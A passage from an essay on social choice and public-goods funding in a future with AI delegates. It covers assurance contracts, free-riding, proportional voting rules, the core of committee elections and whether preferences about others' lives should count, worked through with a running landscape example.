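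Larger groups have more trouble. Forethought points out that a contract requiring all of a good's supporters to sign is brittle. It fails if one person irrationally refuses, or if the organiser is wrong about someone's preferences. Lowering the requirement to 90% makes the contract less brittle but brings back free-riding, since any one signature is then unlikely to decide the outcome.

Forethought works through an example with 1,000 people who each value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Under the contract, each signer pays $1 if at least 900 people sign. Success is worth $9 to each person, so someone whose signature is decisive gains $8, but this happens only if exactly 899 others sign. If 900 or more others sign, an extra signer loses $1 without changing whether the contract succeeds. If everyone signs with the same probability, the expected gain and loss balance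 when that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time.

The result can be much worse in a large population. With 100 million people who each value consensium at 0.001% of private spending, the contract would give everyone a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1, but its chance of success is 0.001%. If they valued consensium a hundred times as much, the chance would be 99%.

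These figures assume that people sign independently, with equal probability. AI delegates could instead draw lots to choose exactly 900 signers, each of whom would then be decisive. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that efficient voluntary outcomes exist for all-or-nothing public goods, so people who want to save a single landscape might be able to do so voluntarily. But a contract among 900 chosen signers would fail if any one of them refused, like any other contract that needs everyone. A reserve list would reduce that risk, but signers could then drop out and let someone on the list pay.

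*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes contracts in which the organiser also pays the signers if the contract fails. This makes signing more attractive to people who expect failure. Forethought doubts that it helps enough, because free-riders hope the contract will succeed without them, in which case the organiser pays nothing. Another method, quadratic funding, matches people's donations, but someone has to supply the matching money.

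### Secrets and the right to stay out

Contracts are harder to design when people can hide how much they care. Suppose a project costs 1 unit per person, and each person values it at either 0 or 4, with equal probability. In a large group the project is almost certainly worthwhile, since it is worth about 2 units per person. Those who value it at 0 won't pay anything voluntarily. Those who value it at 4 can pretend to value it at 0, and doing so will hardly ever change whether the project goes ahead. The organiser therefore can't charge them much either, and can't cover the cost. The theorem by Mailath and Postlewaite that limits Krier's bargaining clubs applies here too.

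Even if superintelligent delegates could prove what their clients want, that wouldn't be enough to get shared goods funded. In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, Saijo and Yamato (2010) assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and can choose whether to join a funding scheme. Those who stay out pay nothing but still enjoy whatever the others provide.

In one example, the scheme charges two people, Mia and Tom, according to how much each values the public good. Mia has 3 units of wealth and Tom has 4. If x is what a person keeps and y is the amount of the public good, Mia's utility is x + 2 ln y and Tom's is x + 3 ln y. Mia pays 2 units if she takes part, and Tom pays 3.

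| Who takes part | Public good | Mia's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only Tom | 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 |
| Only Mia | 2 | 2.39 | 6.08 |

If Mia expects Tom to take part, she does better by staying out, and the same is true for Tom. One of them will probably provide a smaller amount alone.

The temptation to stay out grows with the size of the group. Saijo and Yamato also consider preferences in which a number α between 0 and 1 is the weight a person gives to private consumption. The person who would contribute least stays out if α is above 0.5 in a group of two, about 0.03 in a group of ten and about 0.0001 in a group of a thousand. In a group of a thousand, even someone who cares almost entirely about the public good would have a reason to let the others contribute.

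Nobody gains by staying out, however, if only the organiser can provide the good and can cancel it unless everyone joins. This exception could matter for unique things such as Earth, whose owner might be in this position because nobody else can provide another one. But the owner would need to identify every supporter and be willing to destroy the planet if one of them refused.

Krier's agents would almost eliminate the transaction costs of bargaining, but that may not be enough to reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, separate the choice to join a negotiation from the bargaining among those who join. They find that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome.

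In experiments on the game that Dixit and Olson describe, Hong and Lim (2016) found that voluntary participation did less damage than predicted, especially in larger groups, although results still fell short of full efficiency. Saijo and Yamato mention other experiments in which cooperation emerged through spite. Delegates that cared only about their clients' interests would have no such spite, so they might cooperate less than people do.

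In theory, too, large groups can sometimes succeed. According to *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), a very large group becomes either certain to succeed or certain to fail, depending on how quickly the fraction of members who must contribute falls as the group grows. A good with a fixed price, such as sparing Earth, has an advantage because each new supporter lowers the fraction who must contribute.

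### Changing one's values to avoid paying

Advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. In Forethought's example, people expect an organiser to offer everyone who values consensium a contract that it is in their interest to sign. Someone could alter their own mind beforehand so that they no longer valued consensium. The organiser would then leave them out, knowing they would refuse any contract. Judged by their original values, they would benefit from the consensium without contributing. But everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all change their values, nobody will contribute.

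The organiser could announce in advance that the contract must include everyone who has ever valued consensium. Changing one's values would then make the contract fail, so nobody would have a reason to do it. But people might change their values before the announcement, so organisers and potential free-riders would race to commit first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill calls it an open problem to design a system that allows beneficial trades without rewarding people who modify themselves, pretend or extort.

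### Cooperation with distant strangers

Free-riding disappears if a person's choice is closely tied to everyone else's. Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on this idea. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, illustrates it with two AIs that run identical code and must each decide whether to cooperate. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other will probably make the same choice, so if one cooperates, that is strong evidence that the other will too.

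A very large universe may contain huge numbers of agents who make decisions much as we do, in places we can never reach. If someone spends a dollar on consensium, their choice is evidence that many of these agents will do the same. The person values all of that consensium, wherever it is, but has little use for other agents' copies of themselves. In Forethought's model, choosing consensium over private goods is worthwhile if the agents who share the person's taste for consensium outnumber those who share their private tastes by more than 5 billion to one, assuming that all their choices are equally correlated. Even a dictator would then fund consensium, and nobody could gain by letting others pay, because deciding to free-ride would be evidence that the others would too.

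The argument assumes that the universe contains enough similar agents, that people care about what happens in places they can never affect, and that they treat their choices as evidence about other agents' choices. Someone who counts only what their choice causes would buy copies, since no purchase on Earth can affect an unreachable galaxy.

Even agents who accept all this have to work out what to do for one another without talking, which Treutlein argues is a bargaining problem. To reach an efficient outcome, everyone must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, but it is unclear what the disagreement point should be when nobody negotiates. The Nash solution is a natural choice, but sometimes a subgroup could do better by leaving the deal. The gains also shrink as agents become less confident that other kinds of agents exist. In one of Treutlein's examples, halving this confidence cuts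 the gains to about a quarter.

This kind of cooperation could help a minority whose values are common elsewhere in the universe. For example, a billion people who want more happy lives might have many distant allies. It would do less for people who love one valley, since distant agents have never heard of it. They might get help if they cared about something slightly different and more general, such as the survival of every civilisation's home planet.

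### What taxes do for a minority

A government can prevent free-riding by making people pay. Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts but now thinks taxation is the best approach. Social norms also encourage people to contribute, but they probably work best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for shared goods they vote for, and it warns against splitting the future into millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

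In the model, this could leave a minority much worse off. Suppose 9 billion of the 10 billion people value consensium and the rest don't. If the 9 billion fund it alone through a perfect contract, each supporter's utility is about 456, and the others keep the 260 they get from comforts and copies. If the supporters instead vote to impose an equal tax on everyone, they choose $9,900 per person. Their own utility rises to 505, but each dissenter's falls from 260 to 10. Total utility would still be higher under the tax, because nine people gain about 49 each for every person who loses 250.

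Taxes can also hurt a minority in the landscape example. Suppose the eight who don't care about the view vote to convert the valley and build a stadium. The stadium costs each of the ten parties 1 unit and is worth 2 units to each of the eight. The other two lose their view and pay for a stadium they don't want, so they end up with 21 units each, while the eight end up with 23 each.

A tax could also save the landscape. If the government took 9 units from each of the two who love the view and divided the money among the other eight, the two would have 26 units each and the eight would have 22.25. All ten would be better off than after conversion, so the vote could be unanimous. But the government would have to know who loved the view, and the two would have a reason to deny it. The eight might also vote for a higher tax, and the two would have to pay it even if it exceeded 13 each, the most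 they would agree to pay in a voluntary deal.

People may also disagree about whether a good is worth having at all. Forethought worries that a coalition might fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or set aside large parts of space as nature preserves, which its essay treats as having no value. Someone who wanted the preserves would probably object that a galaxy full of consensium has no value.

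### Why politicians provide public goods

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies would continue to provide public goods in the far future. They draw on selectorate theory, which is about what leaders must do to stay in power. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend, either on gifts to supporters or on a public good worth 5 units to each resident. A dictator who needs only ten supporters can give them 100 units each. A democratic leader who needs a thousand could give them only 1 unit each, so they would do better to provide the public good.

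Goldstein and Salib contrast this with Forethought's perspective, which focuses on what voters want and the problems that arise when they want different things. Selectorate theory explains why a leader would provide public goods instead of private favours, but a leader still has to choose which public goods to provide. A leader who needs six votes out of ten can get them all from the eight parties who don't care about the landscape.

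Like Krier, they expect AI to lower the transaction costs of bargaining over externalities, though they acknowledge that information problems can persist even when those costs are low. Dixit and Olson's result suggests that people's freedom to stay out of the bargaining could be a problem too.

*Liberalism Forever* proposes to protect minorities through rights, and through votes and legislatures that let groups compromise. It describes many levels of government, from single planets to large parts of the reachable universe, with broader governments imposing weaker requirements. This system would suit a dispute over a valley, which one planet's government could settle. It would be less useful to people in many galaxies who wanted to save Earth, because only the broadest governments could tax them all, and those governments would have the least power to do so.

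Requiring more votes would give the two landscape lovers more influence. If a leader needed nine of ten votes, at least one of the two would have to agree. But any other two parties could also block a decision, including two who cared only about what they could get in exchange for their consent.

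## Giving minorities a proportional say over shared decisions

Proportional methods protect minorities without giving them a veto by letting them win some decisions and lose others. When a group has to make decisions about many landscapes, for example, a fifth of the parties can get their way on about a fifth of the decisions.

Majority voting doesn't guarantee minorities a proportional say. If the same eight people outvote the other two on every question, the two always lose. The eight may not want what they vote for, either. Forethought mentions that people sometimes vote to signal allegiance to a social group, so a majority could abolish something a minority treasures just to show its allegiance.

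### Ten landscapes

Suppose ten parties must decide whether to keep or convert each of ten landscapes. Two parties want to keep them all, and the other eight want to convert them all. Nobody makes side payments, and each party's utility is the number of landscapes decided as it prefers. If the parties decide each landscape by majority vote, they keep none.

*Maximum Nash welfare* is the rule that picks the outcome with the largest product of utilities. It is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero for everyone, applied to a whole list of decisions. If the group keeps k landscapes, the product is

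k² × (10 − k)⁸.

| Landscapes kept | Product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 43.0 million |
| 2 | 67.1 million |
| 3 | 51.9 million |
| 4 | 26.9 million |

The rule therefore keeps two landscapes out of ten, in proportion to the two parties out of ten who want them.

The proportional rule's outcome doesn't depend on how strongly one party feels compared with another. Suppose, as in the landscape example, that keeping each landscape were worth 13 units to each of the two parties who want it kept, and converting it were worth 2 units to each of the other eight. Every product would grow by the same factor, so the rule would still keep two landscapes. Keeping all ten would be worth 100 units more in total than converting them all, but keeping two is worth only 20 more. With side payments, the parties could have gained the whole 100. But the proportional rule works for parties with no money, and no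 party gains by claiming to care more about everything.

Taking turns gives the same result here, because each party decides what happens to one landscape and so the two keep one each. But Conitzer and colleagues point out that turn-taking can be wasteful, because another outcome may be better for some parties and worse for none. They also consider the *leximin* rule, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. This rule would keep five landscapes, because the number of parties on each side doesn't affect it.

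### What each party is owed

Conitzer and colleagues write a party's proportional share, one nth of what it would get if it made every decision, as

Propᵢ = (1/n) × Σₜ uᵢᵗ(max),

where uᵢᵗ(max) is the most that party i could get from decision t. In the ten-landscape case, everyone's share is 10/10 = 1. Keeping a single landscape satisfies both preservers at once, so proportionality requires only one, although the two make up a fifth of the group.

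Even when a group chooses several goods, it may be unable to give everyone their share. Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar (2021) give an example in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods*. Two people must choose three public goods out of six. One person wants the first three and the other wants the last three. Each is entitled to 1.5 of the goods they want, but one of them will get at most one.

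Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose weaker standards. *Proportionality up to one issue* requires that each party could reach its share if the group changed one decision in its favor. For some decision t,

uᵢ(c) − uᵢᵗ(c) + uᵢᵗ(max) ≥ Propᵢ,

where c is the outcome. Converting all ten landscapes passes this test, since changing one decision would give each preserver the 1 it is owed. The *round robin share* is what a party could be sure of if everyone took turns and it went last. That is also 1 here, so this standard does require the group to keep a landscape.

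Maximum Nash welfare always satisfies proportionality up to one issue, and it gives each of n parties at least 1/n of its round robin share. Garg and colleagues prove the same guarantees for groups that choose a fixed number of public goods, provided they choose at least as many goods as there are parties. They also show that finding an outcome with maximum Nash welfare is NP-hard even for two parties, so no known method is fast in every case.

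Now suppose the two preservers care about only one of the ten landscapes, and the other eight parties still want to convert all ten. Each preserver's proportional share is 1/10. Converting the landscape they care about gives them nothing, so it violates proportionality, but it still satisfies proportionality up to one issue because changing that one decision would give them everything they want. Their round robin share is zero, since a party that chose last might find its landscape already converted. Both weaker standards therefore allow the group to convert the only landscape the two want to preserve.

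Fain and colleagues criticise proportionality up to one issue on similar grounds, noting that every outcome satisfies it when there are fewer decisions than parties.

Maximum Nash welfare goes further than the standard requires. The product of the parties' utilities is zero if the group converts the treasured landscape, and reaches its maximum of 1² × 9⁸ if the group keeps that landscape and converts the other nine. The rule would protect the landscape even if only one party cared about it.

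### What each group is owed

The *core* extends proportionality from individuals to groups. In the version that Fain and colleagues study, a group S can object to an outcome c if there is another outcome c′ such that

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(c′) ≥ uᵢ(c) for every member i of S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. |S| is the number of members. A fifth of the parties can therefore object if a fifth of what they could have had is better than what they got. An outcome is in the core if no group can object.

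In the original ten-landscape case, the core contains only outcomes that keep exactly two landscapes. If the group keeps fewer, the two preservers object because they are owed a fifth of the ten. If it keeps more, the eight who want conversion object because they are owed eight conversions. If the two preservers value only one landscape, the core protects that one too. Losing it would leave them with 0, less than the 0.2 they are owed, while keeping it still gives the eight nine conversions, one more than they are owed.

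But an exact core outcome may not exist. Suppose there is only one landscape. The two object if the group converts it, and the eight object if the group keeps it. Each side must get part of what it wants in a core outcome, but the landscape goes entirely to one side or the other. In the previous case, the eight could get their share from the other nine landscapes.

Having more decisions doesn't always help. In an example from Fain and colleagues, ten parties share thirteen decisions. Eight can each benefit any one party, and five can each benefit any two. That makes 18 benefits, too few for everyone to get two, so either someone gets none or at least two parties get only one. If two parties with one benefit each had made all the decisions themselves, they could have had nine each. They are two-tenths of the parties, and two-tenths of nine is 1.8, so they can object that they are 0.8 short.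 With more parties, this shortfall approaches 1.

Fain and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a group makes separate public decisions, some outcome is always within 2 of the core. They scale each party's utility so that its most valuable single alternative is worth 1. An outcome is within 2 of the core if there is no group whose members are all owed at least 2 more than they got, with at least one owed more than that. For goods with different costs that compete for a budget, the bound is larger but grows slowly with the size of the problem.

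An allowed shortfall of 2 matters little when there are many decisions. With a hundred landscapes, two preservers out of ten would be owed 20 and guaranteed at least 18. With ten landscapes they are owed two, so the guarantee would still hold if none were preserved. It also doesn't protect a minority that treasures one particular landscape.

The rule behind this guarantee adds 1 to each party's utility, multiplies the results, and chooses the outcome with the largest product. If two parties treasure one landscape, the product is 2² × 10⁸ = 400 million if it survives and 11⁸ = 214 million if it doesn't, so the landscape is kept. If only one party treasures it, the product is 2.0 billion if it survives and 2.4 billion if it doesn't, so the landscape is lost.

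| Rule | Two parties want all ten landscapes | Two parties want only one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Keeps none | Lost |
| Taking turns | Keeps two | Depends on who goes first |
| Largest product of utilities | Keeps two | Survives |
| Largest product after adding 1 | Keeps one | Survives |
| Leximin | Keeps five | Survives |

The 1 is added because the plain product can give a few narrow wishes too much power. Suppose ten parties each care only about preserving a different landscape. Ten others want to convert all ten landscapes, and each of them gets 1 from a converted landscape and 0.1 from a preserved one. Converting any landscape would leave one party with nothing and make the product zero, so maximizing the plain product preserves all ten. Each converter then gets 1 in total, although they are half of the parties and half of their maximum would be 5.

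Adding 1 reverses the result, and the group converts every landscape. Fain and colleagues consider this outcome fairer, because half the population agrees on what it wants and the other half doesn't. But ten parties each lose the only thing they care about, even though the converters could have spared any one landscape with little loss to themselves.

### Personal prices

A lottery can satisfy the core even when there is only one landscape. One way to find a suitable lottery is to give each party a token and let it buy chances of the outcome it wants. Because everyone gets the same outcome, the prices have to differ from party to party. Economists call the result a *Lindahl equilibrium*, after Erik Lindahl.

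Let x(a) be the chance of outcome a, and pᵢ(a) the price in tokens that party i would pay to get a for certain. The lottery and prices are in equilibrium if

- each party can afford the lottery, so Σₐ pᵢ(a) x(a) ≤ 1
- no party could buy anything it would like better with its token
- everyone's prices for an outcome add up to n if the outcome has any chance of happening, and to at most n otherwise.

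For the landscape, each of the two preservers faces a price of 5 tokens for certain survival and nothing for conversion, so one token buys a one-in-five chance of survival. Each of the other eight faces a price of 1.25 tokens for certain conversion and nothing for survival, so one token buys a four-in-five chance of conversion. All ten therefore choose the same lottery. Their prices for either outcome add up to 10 tokens, since 2 × 5 = 8 × 1.25 = 10.

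*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* reviews a result that connects these prices with the product rule. When parties value lotteries by their average benefit, the Lindahl lotteries are exactly those that maximise Nash welfare. They are also the lotteries x for which

(1/n) × Σᵢ vᵢ(y)/vᵢ(x) ≤ 1

for every other lottery y, where vᵢ is party i's benefit. In other words, no switch can raise the parties' benefits by a positive percentage on average.

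This explains why such a lottery is in the core. For a group S to object, y would have to give each member at least n/|S| times what it gets from x, and give at least one member more. The ratios for S's members alone would then add up to more than n, which the inequality rules out.

*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) shows how such prices relate to bargaining. In its model, everyone also gets an equal budget of artificial money, but the probabilities a person buys can't add up to more than 1. This limit means there can be several equilibria. In one example, Ann and Bob share a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann should clearly get the peanut butter cake, but there is more than one reasonable way to divide the chocolate one.

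Ann can argue that the peanut butter cake isn't in dispute, so they should split the chocolate cake equally. Bob can argue that they would have taken one cake each if he weren't allergic to peanut butter, so he should get all of the chocolate cake. The Nash solution gives Bob the whole chocolate cake, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him two-thirds of it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that each of these divisions can be supported by prices.

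More generally, the equilibria match a set of outcomes called the equitable solution, which always includes the Nash solution. For two people, it contains every efficient outcome that gives each of them at least the midpoint between their worst and best results. Setting personal prices therefore doesn't settle which bargaining rule is fairest. Someone still has to choose between the equilibria, and setting the prices requires knowing what everyone wants.

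### When the decision is about a harm

A group could also describe the landscape decision as a choice between harms, since conversion harms the two who love the view and preservation harms the eight who want the energy. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* shows that fair rules for benefits don't carry over directly to harms.

The paper defines a Lindahl equilibrium for harms, in which each party must accept a minimum amount of harm, measured at its personal prices. If each party suffers 1 when it loses the decision, one such equilibrium keeps the landscape with a probability of four-fifths, instead of one-fifth. The two parties that want to keep it then suffer a fifth of the time and the other eight suffer four-fifths, so each group bears harm in proportion to its size. This makes sense for chores, since eight people can do four times as much washing-up as two, but less sense for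 a landscape, where one decision harms everyone in a group at once.

The core is also hard to define for harms. A group that objects to a division of chores must show that its members would be better off doing all the chores themselves, with the burden scaled down to the group's size. But a group that changes a public decision can't keep the resulting harm to itself. One of the paper's two proposed replacements, the *bounded-externality core*, links the harm that a group may accept for itself to the harm it imposes on outsiders. In one example with two people, this core always selects an option that harms the first person by ½ and the second by 1, although the alternative would harm the first by 1 and the second not at all.

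In the *completion core*, a group controls a share of the lottery equal to its share of the population, and its members assume the worst about the rest. It can object to a lottery x if there is a lottery y such that

(|S|/n) × cᵢ(y) + ((n − |S|)/n) × cᵢ(max) ≤ cᵢ(x)

for every member, with at least one strict inequality. Here cᵢ is a party's cost and cᵢ(max) is the most it could suffer. In the landscape's case, the two can object if the chance of conversion is above four-fifths, and the eight can object if it is below. The landscape therefore survives with a probability of one-fifth, as it did when the decision was about benefits.

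### A core that always exists

In another version of the core, a group is owed a share of the decisions instead of a share of satisfaction. Suppose n voters must choose k places to protect, and each voter approves of some of the places. A group can claim one place for every n/k members. It can object to the chosen places if it could use its claim to pick a set in which every member approves of more places.

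For years, nobody knew whether every such election had an outcome in the core. In *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, Peters (2025) proved that one exists whenever there are at most eight places to fill or at most 15 candidates. In *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots. Other researchers proved approximate versions. In 2025, one team showed that there is an outcome to which no group can object unless it has 3.651 times the usual number of members, and in 2026 another team reduced this to 2.

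In September 2026, the same three researchers settled the question with *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, which proves that the core is never empty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session. A computer has checked the main theorem in the language Lean.

An example from the May paper, restated in terms of places, shows what was wrong with earlier rules. Three voters must choose 18 of 20 places to protect. The first two both approve of the same ten places, and each also approves of one that the other doesn't. The third approves of the remaining eight.

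*Proportional approval voting*, a rule from 1895, gives each voter 1 point for their first approved place, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. It chooses the set of places with the highest total score. Here it protects the ten shared places and all eight of the third voter's. But the first two voters can claim 12 of the 18 places. With those 12, they could protect the ten they share plus one extra each, giving both voters 11 approved places instead of 10.

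The new proof detects such objections by giving each voter an imaginary budget of 1 to spend on protected places they approve of. Three further conditions apply:

- Each voter keeps at least as much in reserve as they pay for any one place.
- The supporters of a place left unprotected have less than n/k in reserve between them.
- No protected place receives more than n/k.

Here n/k is 3/18, or ⅙. The result of proportional approval voting can't meet these conditions. The first two voters each want a place that wasn't chosen, so each must have less than ⅙ unspent and spend more than ⅚. Together they would spend more than 10/6 on their ten shared places, but those places can receive at most 10/6 in total.

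If the group protects the extra two places and only six of the third voter's places, the budgets work. The first two voters each pay 1/12 per place for their 11 places and have 1/12 left. The third pays 1/7 per place for six places and has 1/7 left.

Payments that meet the conditions rule out objections. If a group proposed a different set of places, each member would gain more approved places than they lost. They could move their payments from the lost places to new ones and put their reserve towards each new place. Because the reserve is at least as large as any payment, each member would offer at least 1 in total. But the conditions limit the offers for each place, so the group's offers would total less than n/k per place, and the group would be too small to claim all those places.

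The new rule finds suitable payments by maximising a score that is higher when voters spread their budgets more evenly. If the supporters of an unprotected place had n/k or more in reserve, swapping it for one of the protected places would raise the score. When no swap can raise the score, all the conditions hold. Becker and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a core outcome in a reasonable time, even for large elections.

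The theorem applies when every place takes up the same amount of a fixed quota and voters either approve of a place or don't. A minority also needs enough members to claim a place. If ten voters choose four places, a group needs at least 2.5 voters to claim one, so two voters who love the same valley have no protection. If 10 billion people choose a hundred things to preserve, it takes 100 million of them to claim one.

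Approval ballots also treat everything a voter approves of as equally important. Suppose ten voters choose ten items, and the two who love the valley also approve of several designs for road signs. The group can choose two of those designs and refuse the valley, because two voters out of ten are owed only two of the ten items. Those two voters would do better to approve only the valley.

The theorem doesn't cover a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep each of ten landscapes. Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, offer a weaker guarantee that does cover them. In their basic version, a group deserves ℓ wins if, for every possible set T of other decisions, either the group could add ℓ wins that all its members want, or

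|S|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ).

If a group deserves ℓ wins, at least one of its members must get that many. In the ten-landscape case, this guarantees the preservers two landscapes. But if they care about only one landscape, converting it conflicts with their wish, and they deserve to keep it only if |S|/n is greater than 1/(1 + 1), so they would have to be a majority.

### Saving votes for what matters most

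Some voting methods let people decide where to use their influence. With *storable votes*, everyone gets one vote per decision but can save votes for later. With *cumulative voting*, people get all their votes at once and can put several on the same option.

Suppose each of the ten parties has ten votes, and the eight who favor conversion put one on each of the ten landscapes. If the two preservers care about only one landscape, they can put all 20 of their votes on it and win by 20 to 8. If they want to preserve all ten, they can save two by putting nine votes on each. This matches the result of maximising the product, but nobody has to calculate it or reveal their utilities.

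But if the eight know which landscape the two treasure, they can put 21 of their 80 votes on it. They still have 59 for the other nine landscapes, where nobody opposes them, so they win everything. Preservers who want to save all ten can hide which ones they will defend. A minority that loves a single famous valley can't do this, and AI delegates could easily coordinate the votes against it. The minority is safer if the eight disagree among themselves about other matters and need their votes there.

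*Quadratic voting* makes concentrating votes harder by charging x² credits for x votes on the same question. With ten credits each, the two can buy about 3.2 votes each for their landscape, or 6.3 in total. They lose to the eight, who each spend one credit per landscape and so cast eight votes on each. If there were 17 landscapes and everyone had 17 credits, the two could cast 8.2 votes and win. But the eight could then overtake them by each moving less than a tenth of a credit from another landscape.

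Parties can manipulate rules that maximise Nash welfare in another way. Suppose two parties must decide whether to keep or convert a lake and two meadows. Both want to keep the lake, which is worth 2 to each of them. The first wants to keep both meadows and the second wants to convert them, and each meadow is worth 1 to either party. If both are honest, the rule keeps the lake and one meadow, and each party gets 3.

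If the first party pretends not to care about the lake, the rule still keeps the lake for the second party and gives the first its preferred outcome on both meadows to compensate. The first party really gets 4, and the second gets only 2. If both pretend, the rule has no basis for keeping the lake, although both want it.

This is a form of free-riding, and *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) finds that it is possible with almost every rule for deciding several issues. When a rule considers all the issues together, though, working out whether free-riding is possible can be computationally hard, even for someone who knows which option will win. If the rule instead takes the issues one by one, free-riding on an early decision can leave a party worse off later. Computational difficulty is a weak safeguard when there are only a few decisions. The two parties with the lake, for example,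 can work out their best lie by comparing a handful of products.

Preventing such lies may require unfair rules. Fain and colleagues cite a theorem showing that when two people divide private goods, an efficient rule can keep both from gaining by lying only if it lets one of them decide everything.

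## Whether wishes about other people's lives should count

Bargains, prices and votes are all based on what people want, and much of what people want concerns how others live. Suppose ten parties each live in their own valley. Two of them practise polygamy, which each values at 10 units. The other eight never see it, but each would give up 3 units to live in a universe without it. The two would lose 20 units in total from a ban and the others would gain 24, so the ban would pass Samuelson's test and also win a vote. With only six objectors, the gain would be 18 units and the ban would fail the test, although life in the two valleys would be the same in both cases.

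Separate territories don't help, because the eight object to what happens inside them. If someone wants nobody anywhere to do a certain thing, every private territory becomes a shared good. The proposals therefore need a policy on *preferences about others' lives*, meaning wishes about what other people do or experience, apart from any effect on the person wishing.

### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen showed that such wishes can set personal liberty against what everyone wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considers methods of ranking outcomes that meet three conditions:

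- The method works whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have a personal matter to decide, meaning a pair of outcomes that their own preference alone ranks.

He proved that no method can meet all three without sometimes ranking outcomes in a circle, which leaves no best choice.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) retells Sen's example of a prude, a "lewd" person and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read the book, but would hate it even more if the lewd person enjoyed it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would get even more enjoyment from the prude's discomfort at reading it. Suppose both start with 10 units. The prude loses 2 by reading the book and 3 if the lewd person reads it. The lewd person gains 2 by reading it and 3 if the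 prude does.

| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| The lewd person | 7 | 12 |
| The prude | 8 | 13 |

If people may decide for themselves what to read, nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, and the lewd person reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both would rather have the prude read it than the lewd person, so each outcome is worse than one of the others.

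Sen concluded that a society should sometimes refuse to do what everyone prefers. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that people should be able to trade their rights away. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd person agreed not to, and a liberal who respects contracts has little reason to stop them. Sen objected that personal liberty then gives way whenever it conflicts with what everyone prefers. He also doubted the deal would happen, because the lewd person couldn't make sure the prude read the book, and either might refuse on principle to bargain over someone else's reading. Chang answers that a refusal on principle would remove the conflict, because the two would no longer both prefer the trade. Enforcement is a practical problem that AI delegates might solve.

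Under Gibbard's reply, wishes about others' lives still count, but people who want to change how others live must compensate them. In the ten valleys, the two polygamists would start with the right to live as they do. The eight objectors could buy them out for 20 to 24 units in total, or 2.5 to 3 units per objector, whereas a ban by vote would leave the two with nothing.

### Dworkin's case for leaving such wishes out

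A more radical answer is to ignore these wishes altogether. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin (1981) separates two ways to defend something that many people want to suppress. One can argue that suppressing it would make the community worse off in the long run, or that it would violate people's rights even if the community were better off. The two polygamists need the second kind of argument, because the ban's total gains exceed its total losses.

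In 1977, Dworkin distinguished a *personal preference*, which is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an *external preference*, which is for how other people should fare. In his example, a white applicant may support a law school that excludes black students because the policy improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. Dworkin argued that adding up preferences is appealing because it treats everyone as an equal. If external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on how much others respect or like them, and adding up preferences no longer treats people as equals. He called this a form of double counting.

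The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*. In his example, some people want a swimming pool and their neighbours, who don't swim, support them out of goodwill. Counting each person's wish once is not double counting, and leaving out the neighbours' wishes would be undercounting. Hart thought the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive when England legalised sex between men in 1967. He also denied that losing a vote means that others regard you as inferior, since the message may only be "You and your supporters are too few."

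Hart was right that counting external preferences isn't double counting, and Chang concedes that it looks that way only to someone who has already decided to exclude them. But Hart's answer to the losing side works only if they can try again. The English reformers could, and they lost several times before they won. If the eight objectors wrote their ban into a permanent settlement of the universe, the two polygamists could never try to overturn it.

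Chang defends the exclusion on different grounds. Anyone who adds up preferences to show equal concern for everybody should give no weight to wishes that deny equal concern, including favouritism towards people like oneself. Moral beliefs may still shape what people want for themselves. An ascetic may live on very little so that others can have more, and someone who disapproves of pornography may ask not to encounter it in public. But their disapproval should not count against what others do in private.

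This would protect the polygamists, but it would also undermine the many moral public goods that depend on external preferences. People might fund Forethought's consensium, for example, because they want others to flourish. Chang notes that Dworkin never defines a "good", and that his distinction may require limiting goods to what the holder of the preference physically experiences. If so, a wish for Earth to survive might not count when it comes from someone in another galaxy, who will never experience Earth.

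### Two bargains, one after the other

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed a private utopia for each person, has also suggested a procedure that sets aside wishes about others' experiences at first and brings them back later. Let xᵢ be everything that person i experiences, x₋ᵢ everything that the other people in the bargain experience, and y anything else people care about that none of them can observe directly. A person's utility u can depend on all three. Kosoy defines a "denosing operator" Dᵢ:

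(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y),

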